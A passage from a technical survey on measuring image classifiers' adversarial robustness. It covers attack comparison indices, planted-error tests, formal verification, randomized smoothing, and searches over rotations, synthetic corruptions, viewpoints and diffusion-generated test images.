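The new combinations are clearly better under ℓ2. AutoAttack remains slightly stronger under ℓ∞, the setting in which most researchers report results, and it used at most 6,691 queries on any of these models. Those queries give only one point on the curve, so to compare whole curves, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes and joined the results with straight lines. This may slightly misstate its AOI.

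The AOI scores are close to 100%, but they measure closeness to the pool's best result, and nobody knows how far that is from the true worst case. The difference can matter. On one ImageNet network, the 12,000-query combination had an AOI of 99.37% under ℓ∞ and left 33.1% robust accuracy at 4/255, while AutoAttack lowered that to 32.2%, a difference of nine images in 1,000. All the attacks in the pool also follow gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the pool can't fairly evaluate defences that hide gradients.

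### Ranking defences without choosing ε

When Scionis and colleagues ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes (ε), 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞. Some movement is inevitable because the ranking at very small ε must approach the ranking by clean accuracy, but a leaderboard with a single ε does not show any of it.

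Their alternative is the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the comparison achieves, which gives a "defense frontier". A model's DOI is the area under its curve divided by the area under this frontier. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the model with the highest DOI scores 87.7%, although it ranks only third at 8/255.

Every model's curve has reached zero by the point where the defence frontier does, so the area under it is the average distance to the nearest error found. Ranking models by DOI is therefore the same as ranking them by that average, and adding a new model changes the other models' scores but not their order. Like any average, the DOI can hide differences at particular distances. In the crossing ℓ2 pair above, the model that is 11 points behind at 0.5 has the slightly higher DOI, 60.4% against 59.5%, but the other model is the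 better choice for a user who expects only small changes to the images.

Scionis and colleagues also propose using the curves to reject weak defences early. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, they stop testing it, because more queries can only lower the curve further. This saves computation, but the established model's curve is also an upper bound, so a better attack on that model could still reverse the order.

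### Planting an error to test the attack

Another way to judge an attack is to give it a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a binarization test that plants an error near each test image and checks whether the attack finds it:

1. Draw random variants of the image well inside the ε limit, and at least one variant exactly at the limit.
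2. Keep all of the network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the inner variants from those at the limit.
3. Check that it separates them perfectly. The variants at the limit are now errors within the allowed distance.
4. Run the original attack on this modified network, starting from the clean image.

An attack passes if it finds an error for at least 95% of the images. Random search with about the same number of queries is the baseline, because a test that random search can pass is too easy.

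Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences whose original evaluations had overstated their robustness. Eleven of the evaluations failed. In one case, the attack found the planted errors for only 4% of images. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, they found that the attack caught every planted error and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

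Two flawed evaluations passed. One attacked the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this because the modified network classifies every clean image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Passing is therefore necessary for a trustworthy evaluation but not sufficient. Because all 13 defences were weak, the study provides little evidence of how often the test would reject a sound evaluation.

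Checking whether an attack finds errors planted in a network is an easy way to detect weak attacks. If the attack misses them, that is a good reason to disregard a robustness claim based on it. But an attack that finds the planted errors may still miss the network's existing ones.

### Proof by bounding and branching

Bound propagation starts from the range of values each pixel may take and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. It then gives, for each wrong label, a lower bound on the correct label's lead in score. If all these bounds are positive, no allowed change can cause an error.

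The ranges computed for each neuron's output are often too wide to prove that the label can't change. Suppose a pixel can change by any amount x from −1 to 1, and two neurons output max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). The correct label's lead is 1.5 minus the sum of the two outputs. Each output can be anything from 0 to 1, so the ranges allow a lead as low as −0.5, which would change the label. But the two neurons can't both be active. Branching splits the problem into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. In each half one output is zero, so the lead is at least 0.5, which proves that no allowed change to the pixel changes the label.

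Leading programs carry linear functions of the pixels through the network instead of plain ranges. That would settle this small example without a split, but deep networks still need many splits. Each split can double the number of cases, which is why the programs run out of time. If they finish, the answer is exact. Methods that bound without branching are conservative and may fail to certify an image that has no errors.

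VNN-COMP is the yearly competition for such programs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams in 2025, and the 2026 competition had 13 programs. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching. Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came a close second.

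In 2026 the winner settled 80% of the cases on CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Vibecheck settled 89% on a network of similar size for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, had removed the cases that a simpler method could already prove, so these percentages are not shares of ordinary test images. On two tiny vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN settled only 61.5% of cases at ℓ∞ = 1/255. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all of them, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and this one excludes nearly all images with known errors, so it is unlikely to reveal a false proof. α,β-CROWN also settled all 18 cases on VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but some of these cases allowed only one pixel to change.

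A certificate can thus be wrong if the software that produced it has a bug. One competition benchmark plants errors in networks, much as the binarization test does, and checks whether a program "proves" that they don't exist. PGD rarely finds these errors. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth in the competition, was penalized for eight answers on this benchmark, and α,β-CROWN for one. Rounding is a subtler problem, because many programs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, whereas a computer running the network rounds at every step.

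At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255, the best certified accuracy among the competition's specially trained networks is 35.49%, with a clean accuracy of 57.19%. The verification program ran out of time on only 1.34% of images, so we know this network's worst-case accuracy to within about a percentage point. RobustBench's leading network has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, but this was measured with an attack, which can't rule out a much lower worst-case accuracy.

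### Proof by adding noise

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an image many times, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common label. If the top label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, the new classifier's answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

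$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With two labels this becomes $R = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For σ = 0.5, a top label with a probability of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and one with 99% gives 1.16.

The proof shows that, among all networks with the same $p_A$, the one that would lose the top label soonest as the image moves has a flat boundary facing the direction of movement. For this network, moving the image by r lowers the top label's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$, which reaches one half at r = R. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate where an ordinary network's nearest error lies. Here the formula gives a guarantee for the smoothed classifier, but not for the network inside it.

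Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong, which allows for up to ten false certificates, on average, in a test of 10,000 images. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and about 2.5σ with 1,000, even if every copy gets the same label.

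In 2019, randomized smoothing produced an ImageNet classifier with 57% clean accuracy and 37% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, a change of that size alters each color value by less than 1/255, far below the 4/255 that RobustBench uses.

Smoothing works with networks of any size, but it remains slow. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that it still usually requires tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation almost tenfold on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network near the image.

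*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids sampling by using a network whose output can never move further than its input, measured by ℓ2 distance. Most of its layers rotate or shift features without stretching them. The correct label's lead then gives a safe radius directly, with no sampling error. Earlier networks of this kind seldom had more than a few hundred million parameters, while this one has up to two billion. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy is 41.2% at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), with 57.0% clean accuracy. A version trained for a radius of 1 has 22.4% certified and 41.0% clean accuracy. The smoothed classifier from 2019 still has much higher certified accuracy at that radius, but it needs 100,000 noisy copies per image.

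These proofs cover only changes within the stated set. An ℓ2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, for example, excludes shifting most photographs sideways by one pixel. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

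## Searching over corruptions, rotations and viewpoints

Rotation, fog and a new camera position can change an image far more than small pixel limits allow, but each can be described by settings that are easy to interpret. A tester can search over these settings instead of every pixel, and the best search method depends on how many settings there are.

### From pixels to parameters

The perturbation set contains every changed image T(x; θ) with θ in Θ, where θ denotes the settings and Θ is the range the tester allows.

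The simplest method is grid search. The tester picks a few values for each parameter, tries every combination, and counts the image as an error if the model misclassifies it under any of them. With m values for each of d parameters, there are m^d combinations to test. Three parameters are manageable, but a camera has six (three for position and three for orientation), and ten values of each make a million images.

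Worst-of-k, a method that needs less computation, draws k random settings and keeps the one on which the model does worst. If 20% of the settings fool the model on a given image, ten draws have an 89% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance falls to about 10% if only 1% of the settings do.

If the program that applies the change is differentiable, the tester can also follow gradients. With x′ = T(x; θ), the chain rule gives

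$$\nabla_\theta L = J^{\top}\,\nabla_{x'} L,$$

where J records how each pixel responds to each parameter. PGD then works on θ just as it does on pixels. Black-box optimisers do without gradients but, unlike random draws, use the results of earlier tries to choose the next one.

### Rotations and shifts

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared three ways of searching for the rotations and shifts that cause misclassification, namely grid search, the worst of 10 random choices, and gradient search. Rotations could be up to 30° in either direction, and shifts up to roughly 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. The grid combined 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, giving 775 versions of each image. The gradient search took 200 steps from a random starting point. The table gives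 accuracy for normally trained networks.

| Dataset | Clean | One random change | Worst of 10 | Gradient search | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

Ten random draws found more errors than 200 gradient steps on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the gradient search did no better than a single random change.

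The CIFAR-10 row also shows that errors cluster on certain images. If every image had the same 39% chance of an error per draw, accuracy after ten draws would be below 1%, not 20%. Engstrom and colleagues report that most images were misclassified at only a few grid points, while a significant fraction were misclassified at 20% or more of them. Random draws quickly find errors on the second group, but finding the few errors on the first takes something closer to a full grid search.

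Gradient-based search did poorly because the loss rises and falls many times as the angle or shift changes. Suppose the loss has a small peak at 8°, where the model is still right, and a much higher one at −20°, where it is wrong. A gradient search that starts at 5° climbs to 8° and stops, while a grid with 2° steps also tests −20°. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that gradients fail because the search has only three parameters, so it may reach a point where no small change raises the loss. When thousands of pixels can change, some small change usually still raises it.

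This is a reason not to rely on one gradient search per image, but gradients can still be useful. If a tester starts gradient searches from ten random points and keeps the worst image seen along the way, the result will be at least as good as worst-of-10 on the same points. The grid can also miss the true worst case, because errors can lie between its angles, which are 2° apart, or between its ImageNet shifts, which are 12 pixels apart.

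Rotating or shifting an image also pushes part of it out of the frame, which might explain the errors. To check, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole image in view and trained new networks on the bordered images. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

On ImageNet, training on randomly rotated and shifted images improved worst-case accuracy much less than average-case accuracy. Accuracy under one random change rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, but accuracy on the worst change found by grid search rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Training on the worst of ten random changes raised grid-search accuracy to 52.8%. All these networks are from 2017 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparison of search methods is still useful.

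### Optimised snow and fog

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) turned corruptions such as snow and fog into attacks. Its benchmark, ImageNet-UA, tests classifiers against attacks that developers are asked not to use in training. A 2023 revision by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to 19 attacks, eight of which make up the main score.

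In the revised version, the Snow attack works as follows:

1. Scatter points at random over an empty grid and give each one an intensity.
2. Apply a filter that turns each point into a snowflake, and lay the flakes over the photograph.
3. Compute how the model's loss responds to each flake's intensity, and adjust the intensities to raise it.
4. If the ℓ2 size of the intensities exceeds the limit ε, bring it back within the limit. Repeat for 100 steps.

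The 2019 version also adjusts the direction of the snowfall. Among the other attacks, Fog adjusts the parameters of an algorithm that normally draws random fog, Pixel sets how coarse each block of the image becomes, and Elastic bends the image by moving its pixels along a smooth displacement field.

These variables are easy to interpret, but there can be many of them. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, Elastic has about 100,000 displacements before smoothing. The number of variables probably explains why gradients work well here and not for rotations. Kaufmann and colleagues found that average accuracy was 74.1% under random search with 1,000 tries per image and 7.2% under gradient search.

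Kang and colleagues found that random versions of their attacks barely affected classifiers, while optimised versions caused confident errors. In their example images, the optimised snowflakes are fainter than the random ones, so the pattern of the snow can matter more than the amount. Kaufmann and colleagues' results on 1,000 images for a ResNet-50 with 75.2% clean accuracy support this for some attacks but not all.

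| Attack | Accuracy, random version | Accuracy, optimised version |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 74.8% | 3.1% |
| JPEG | 74.3% | 0% |
| Pixel | 74.1% | 4.8% |
| Elastic | 62.8% | 22.2% |
| Glitch | 55.8% | 10.0% |
| Wood | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| Gabor | 47.7% | 30.4% |
| Kaleidoscope | 6.3% | 4.3% |

Random snow lowers the network's score by less than half a point, while optimised snow lowers it by 72 points. Kaleidoscope, which covers the picture with coloured polygons, does nearly all its damage before any optimisation, so we can infer little about worst-case search from a low score under this attack.

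At the benchmark's medium strength, people chose the right label for about 91% of attacked images and 95.4% of clean ones. Glitch was the outlier at 80.2%, and raters marked 16% of its images as corrupted or ambiguous.

### Making strengths comparable

The ε values of 15 for Snow and 0.25 for Elastic are in different units, so a benchmark needs another way to match the attacks' strengths. Kang and colleagues used adversarial training for this. For each attack A, they trained networks against A and recorded the best accuracy any of them reached at each ε, which they call the adversarial training accuracy (ATA).

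The smallest useful ε is the largest at which such a network does about as well as an ordinary network on clean images. The largest is the point where its accuracy falls below 25% or where the images start to confuse people. Kang and colleagues doubled ε repeatedly between these limits, then chose the six sizes whose ATA values best matched those of the ℓ∞ attack. A model's score against the attack is

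$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

If the six ATA values add up to 330 and the model's accuracies add up to 165, the model scores 50. Testing only one size can be misleading. For example, a network trained against ℓ2 attacks seemed to resist Elastic at small sizes but failed at larger ones. The drawback is that the scale depends on one reference network, much as ImageNet-C's depends on AlexNet.

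Kaufmann and colleagues use a simpler score, the average accuracy over the eight main attacks at one of three strengths. The best model in their main results was DINOv2, with 27.7% at medium strength. An attacker who can choose among the eight attacks for each image would reduce DINOv2's accuracy to at most 14.2%, its accuracy under Snow alone.

Even the 27.7% figure may be too high, because the ImageNet-UA attacks use PGD, which can miss errors that stronger attacks find. Under pixel changes of up to 4/255, ordinary PGD left DINOv2 with 15.3% accuracy, but the two versions of APGD from AutoAttack reduced it to zero. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that future work compare against AutoAttack.

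### Choosing where to put the corruption

*Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) presents a black-box search that places noise or blur on selected parts of an image. The framework divides an ImageNet picture into squares of 8 × 8 pixels and measures how the probability of the correct label changes when each square gains or loses distortion. A reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards which actions work, then decides how many squares to distort and how many to restore. Its reward is the shift in probability towards wrong labels, divided by the ℓ2 size of the added change.

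Restoring squares lets the agent correct earlier choices. A planner that looked d moves ahead would need computation that grows as N^d, where N is the computation needed to examine one move. Sarkar and colleagues' method examines only the current image, so each decision takes about N.

Every attack on a ResNet-50 succeeded. Gaussian noise needed 166 queries per image on average and an ℓ2 change of 2.48, while blur needed 201 queries and a change of 5.33.

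Sarkar and colleagues then saved the images at five levels of distortion and compared them with ImageNet-C. At the highest level, their noise had an average ℓ2 size of 58.8, compared with 99.3 for ImageNet-C, and their blur averaged 25.6, compared with 79.8. The table shows accuracy across all levels for images made against the ResNet-50. The blur comparison is inexact because ImageNet-C uses defocus blur rather than Gaussian blur.

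| Network | Noise, ImageNet-C | Noise, searched | Blur, ImageNet-C | Blur, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked ResNet-50 | 36.6% | 0% | 37.9% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 67.9% | 37.0% | 54.9% | 28.9% |
| DeiT-B, with noise-based training | 89.0% | 81.7% | 57.4% | 59.7% |

Sarkar and colleagues write that their images degrade accuracy more for all the robust models, but their figures contradict this for DeiT-B under blur. The attacked network's 0% accuracy is a result of the procedure, as it was for the networks used to filter ImageNet-A.

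The saved collection is again a fixed test set, so it can expose weaknesses that other networks share with the ResNet-50, but it isn't a worst-case test of those networks.

### Combinations of corruptions

Searching over one kind of change at a time can miss many errors. In Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet tests, accuracy under grid search was 60.4% with shifts alone, 45.0% with rotations alone, and 31.4% with both. Adding small pixel changes lowered accuracy further, and the total drop was roughly the sum of the separate drops. Sarkar and colleagues' agent can also choose a different distortion at each step, but they show only example images of such mixtures.

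The number of combinations grows quickly as corruptions are added, so *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, ICSE, 2026) tries to predict most of the results instead of measuring them. For example, three corruptions with six severity levels each, including zero, make 216 combinations. TestifAI measures the 91 with at most two corruptions (one with none, 15 with one and 75 with two) and predicts the 125 with all three.

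Real corruptions interact, so multiplying a model's accuracies under separate corruptions does not reliably give its accuracy under all of them combined. If they acted independently, a model that stays correct on 90%, 80% and 70% of images under three separate corruptions would stay correct on 50.4% under all three. To account for interactions, Arif and colleagues train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the measured results.

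The method was tested on four image tasks and one language task. Averaged over large groups of corruption combinations, its predictions were off by less than 7%. The hardest group contained only combinations of all three corruptions at severity 3 or higher, and the largest error there was about 11 points. The method needed roughly 60–80% fewer runs of the model than testing every combination. With four corruptions, the tester measures 171 of the 1,296 combinations.

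TestifAI predicts average accuracy under each combination, so it can't show how many images are classified correctly under every combination. A tester can still use the predictions to find the most damaging combinations and check those for errors image by image. Arif and colleagues describe the tool as a way to explore a chosen family of changes, and say it does not apply to gradient-based attacks.

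### Searching for a bad viewpoint

Rotating a flat image shows no new side of the object, so the tester needs a way to render the object from any angle to find viewpoints where the classifier fails. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that fixed sets such as ObjectNet include unusual viewpoints but can't measure performance under the worst one.

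Alcorn and colleagues were the first to search for viewpoints from which a classifier mislabels a 3D object, according to *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023). They used a differentiable renderer, a program that draws a 3D model and computes how each pixel changes as the object or camera moves. This let them compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the viewpoint. They found the classifier highly susceptible to viewpoint changes.

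That method needs a 3D model of every object. ViewFool, a later attack, instead uses a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns an object's shape and appearance from photographs taken at several angles and then draws views that nobody photographed. It also searches for a probability distribution p over viewpoints v rather than for a single one. In outline, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[L(R(v),\,y)\big] + \lambda H(p),$$

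where R(v) is the drawn image, y the correct label, H(p) the entropy of the distribution and λ its weight. Entropy is higher when the distribution is more spread out, so the search favours a whole region of bad viewpoints over one exact position. Such a region matters more in practice, since a real camera rarely lands on an exact position.

Both 2023 papers argue that ViewFool does not find a diverse set of viewpoints that cause misclassification. A chair might be hard to recognise both from above and from behind, and a search that finds only one of these regions would leave the other untested. Both papers propose a more efficient search for varied viewpoints and use the results to train the classifier.

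Recent models such as DINOv3 do better on average on ObjectNet's unusual views, but an average doesn't show how they handle the worst ones. Scale hasn't eliminated the problem either. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) analyses viewpoint instabilities in vision foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that include DINOv3.

Some classifier failures are reasonable. A mug seen from directly below may look like a plain disc, and a person could not name it either. An oracle that determines whether the object is still recognizable is therefore more necessary in a viewpoint search than in a search over small pixel changes.

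### Unsearched changes and imperfect simulations

A search finds failures only along the parameters the tester has chosen to vary. On Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet network, testing only shifts would have given about twice the accuracy that remained when rotations were also allowed. Even the combined search did not cover a rotation of 45° or a change of scale. Adding parameters helps, but it makes the search harder, and some parameters will always be left out.

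The simulated change may also differ from the real one. Real snow changes the light and covers the ground, whereas the Snow attack only adds flakes to an existing photograph. Sarkar and colleagues add noise to a few selected squares and call their distortions natural, but a camera does not normally produce noise in this pattern.

Small details of a simulation can affect the result. Rotating an image leaves empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues filled either with black or with a mirror image of the picture. Networks trained with one filling lost significant accuracy when tested with the other, so some of the measured weakness may come from the corners rather than the rotation.

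Optimisation worsens the mismatch between simulated and real images, because a search will use any flaw in the simulation that raises the loss. Hendrycks and colleagues found a match between artificial and real blur, but they had not optimised the blur against a model. A tester can confirm an error found by a viewpoint search by photographing the real object from that position, but optimised fog is much harder to reproduce. The mismatch matters least for a content filter, because its users edit the digital image directly.

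## Generating new test images with generative models

The searches described so far vary quantities that a tester has chosen, such as pixel values, camera angle or snow density. An image generator learns quantities from photographs, and a search over them can change an animal's coat, pose and background at once. These changes have no natural size limit like ε, so the tester needs another way to keep the image in its original class.

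### Searching a latent space

An image generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. The set of all possible codes is the latent space. VQGAN, a generator from 2021, has an encoder that compresses an image into a code and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. In one common version, the encoder turns a 224 × 224 image into a 14 × 14 grid, where each cell holds one of 16,384 learned patterns. Its developers trained the decoder to produce pictures that look like photographs, so a small move in latent space usually gives another plausible picture.

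To raise the tested model's loss, the search follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the latent code. It uses the chain rule to compute this from the gradient with respect to the pixels, as a gradient search over rotations does for the angle and shifts. A pixel attack follows the pixel gradient directly, and the result often looks like faint noise. Changing the latent code instead limits the search to images that the generator can produce.

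These changes can be much larger than a pixel limit allows. Suppose one latent number controls how dark a dog's coat is, and slightly changing it darkens 10,000 colour values by 0.1 each. The picture still shows a dog, but the ℓ2 size of the change is √10,000 × 0.1 = 10. Under RobustBench's limit of 4/255, no single value may move by more than 0.016, and the largest possible ℓ2 change to an ImageNet image is about 6.1.

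### Raising the loss until other models object

In *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to existing test images:

1. Encode the image with VQGAN.
2. Move the code a small step in the direction that raises the tested model's loss, and decode it.
3. Ask three other models what the new image shows. If the majority still gives the original class, keep the image and return to step 2.
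4. Otherwise, go back to the last accepted image and stop. The search also stops after 50 steps.

Three models vote on the label: CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space so that a picture lies close to its description; CoCa, which is also trained on images and text; and an adversarially trained network from RobustBench. The vote replaces the perturbation bound ε, so the test's reliability depends on how accurately these models label the images.

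The score is perturbed accuracy, measured on the generated images, divided by clean accuracy. For ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin, it is

$$\frac{30.59}{76.26} = 40.1\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{54.93}{81.67} = 67.3\%.$$

The two models are about five points apart on clean images and 24 points apart on generated ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that part of the gap comes from the stronger data augmentation used to train transformers. Dividing perturbed accuracy by clean accuracy can also make a weak model look robust. A classifier with 40% clean and 30% perturbed accuracy would score 75%, higher than Swin. Each model is also tested on its own set of images, which complicates any ranking.

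The table compares ResNet-50 networks with different training. SIN uses pictures repainted in artistic styles, and ANT uses noise optimised to cause errors.

| Training | ImageNet-C accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 30.6% | 40.1% |
| SIN | 45.2% | 30.6% | 40.1% |
| ANT | 50.4% | 30.6% | 40.1% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 38.9% | 50.7% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 58.1% | 42.6% | 55.6% |
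| DAT | 68.0% | 52.6% | 68.7% |

ANT gains 11 points on ImageNet-C but nothing on the generated images. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that some training methods help mainly on corruptions that resemble their own augmentations. The same effect may explain DAT's high score, because DAT trains on adversarial images passed through a VQGAN. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other generators and found that DeepAugment with AugMix stayed ahead of AugMix alone, but they did not include DAT.

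Small differences in the score mean little, because the paper reports scores between 51.7% and 57.8% for what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 network, with 95.38% clean accuracy.

Generated images also cause far fewer errors when a tester reuses them on a different kind of model. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 96.0% on images made against an ordinary network, but only 66.2% on images made against itself. The ordinary network scored 57.8% on its own images. Testing the adversarially trained network only on images saved from the ordinary one would therefore have greatly overstated its robustness.

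The search often shifts an image's colours, so Zhang and colleagues also tested a greyscale network. It scored 44.8%, less than the colour network did, because the search changed shapes instead. The algorithm does not reward realism, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some images look unnatural.

### Steering a diffusion model towards a class boundary

More recent methods use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps. During training, developers add noise to a photograph $x_0$ to get

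$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \beta_t \epsilon,$$

where ε here stands for random noise and not a perturbation limit, and $\beta_t$ grows relative to $\alpha_t$ as t increases. A network learns to predict the noise from $x_t$. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, removes a little of it and repeats. A text prompt can steer the process. The program predicts the noise with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference.

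A tester could add the classifier's gradient at every generation step to push the image towards a wrong label. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) found that this usually produces an ordinary image with an almost invisible adversarial change, much as a pixel attack would. Their method, *NatADiff*, steers the image towards the boundary between two classes. The aim is to produce errors like those in ImageNet-A, which often arise because an image contains something typical of another class.

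Suppose the true class is "tiger" and the wrong label is "toilet paper". At each step, the generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5) predicts the noise with no prompt (e), with the prompt "tiger", and with a prompt naming both. NatADiff combines the predictions:

$$\hat{e} = e + (1-\mu)\,\omega\,(e_{\text{tiger}} - e) + \mu\,\rho\,(e_{\text{both}} - e)$$

With ω = ρ = 7.5 and μ = 0.2, the pull towards "tiger" has weight 6 and the pull towards the mixture has weight 1.5. NatADiff then does three more things:

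- It estimates what the finished picture will look like, averages the tested classifier's scores over several transformed copies, and pushes towards "toilet paper". Tiny pixel patterns rarely survive the transformations, so the push favours visible features.
- During part of the process, it adds noise back and repeats each step five times, which lets the generator repair damage from the push.
- If the classifier does not give the wrong label at the end, it starts again with a stronger push, up to five attempts in all.

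The tester can choose the wrong label at random or use the class whose name is most similar to the true one, as measured by CLIP. Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images for each setting. The table shows how often attacks on a ResNet-50 caused errors in that network and in others not used by the attack. The average covers nine classifiers, including the ResNet-50. ACA is an earlier attack that edits existing photographs with a diffusion model.

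| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | ViT-H | Adversarially trained ResNet | Average | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (photographs) | 5.3% | 10.9% | 3.0% | 5.7% | – |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 10.5% | 3.9% | 18.4% | 0.7 |
| Classifier gradient only, random label | 99.6% | 25.8% | 31.4% | 39.0% | 13.5 |
| ACA | 78.8% | 41.8% | 49.8% | 52.9% | 96.8 |
| NatADiff, random label | 96.9% | 36.8% | 55.3% | 56.8% | 103.1 |
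| NatADiff, similar label | 99.3% | 45.3% | 65.3% | 68.2% | 103.1 |

These percentages are not comparable with robust accuracy because NatADiff starts from noise, so there is no original test image and no perturbation set around it. A success rate of 96.9% measures how reliably the method produces errors, not how many ordinary images have errors nearby.

NatADiff's errors transfer to other classifiers at high rates, but some of them would probably occur without an attack. In their paper on a similar attack, *VENOM*, Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025) gave Stable Diffusion the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with no adversarial push, and a ResNet-50 classified only 40% of the resulting pictures correctly. Collins and colleagues compare NatADiff with photographs and give no such baseline for their generator. In a small test with a weak push, the attacked ResNet-50 got 38% of 50 pictures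 wrong and the other eight classifiers got 26–38% wrong. Since the attacked network did hardly worse than the rest, the pictures or the mixed prompt probably caused most of those errors. NatADiff's transfer rates are higher than that, so the method does cause additional errors, but far fewer than the comparison with photographs suggests.

Most of the method's gain comes from parts other than the boundary prompt. With random labels, leaving out the transformed copies lowers the average success rate from 56.8% to 48.7%, while leaving out the boundary prompt lowers it only to 52.1%. Raising μ to 0.5 increases the rate to 69.5%, but some images then show both objects, or only the wrong one. At μ = 0.2, 22 people each judged 60 images from easily recognised classes and saw the true class in 91% of cases.

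The quality of the generated images depends on the choice of wrong label. Collins and colleagues used the FID, which is lower when two collections of images are more alike. Images generated with random labels were closer to ImageNet-A, a collection of known natural errors, than ordinary photographs were (77.3 against 94.7). Images generated with similar labels were no closer to ImageNet-A than the photographs were (95.9), but they resembled ordinary ImageNet images more than the random-label images did (51.4 against 66.5). Similar labels also tend to produce mild mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of dog.

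Random labels worked badly against ViT-H, despite a success rate of 98.5%. The generator had difficulty producing images that met both demands, and it left visible artefacts. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that these artefacts inflated the rate.

### Adapting the generator to each test

Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, leave the noise and the prompt alone and change how the generator works. Their method, HyNeA, attaches a hypernetwork, a second network that adjusts the first one's internal values. It begins as a copy of some of the generator's layers, connected so that it initially has no effect. For each test, HyNeA proceeds as follows:

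1. Generate a picture from random noise and record the tested model's answer.
2. Feed that answer to the hypernetwork, and generate the picture again.
3. Add up two losses: the pixel distance from the first picture, and how far the model's answer is from a chosen wrong one.
4. Trace the gradient of this sum back through all the denoising steps, update only the hypernetwork, and repeat until the model's answer changes.

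The method does not need known failures to learn from. Weissl and colleagues tested it on ten ImageNet classes with three classifiers, on ten facial attributes such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses" from the CelebA dataset, and on road scenes with the object detector YOLOv8. They compared it with Mimicry, which mixes the latent codes of two images, and GIFTbench, which recombines latent codes and adds noise to them.

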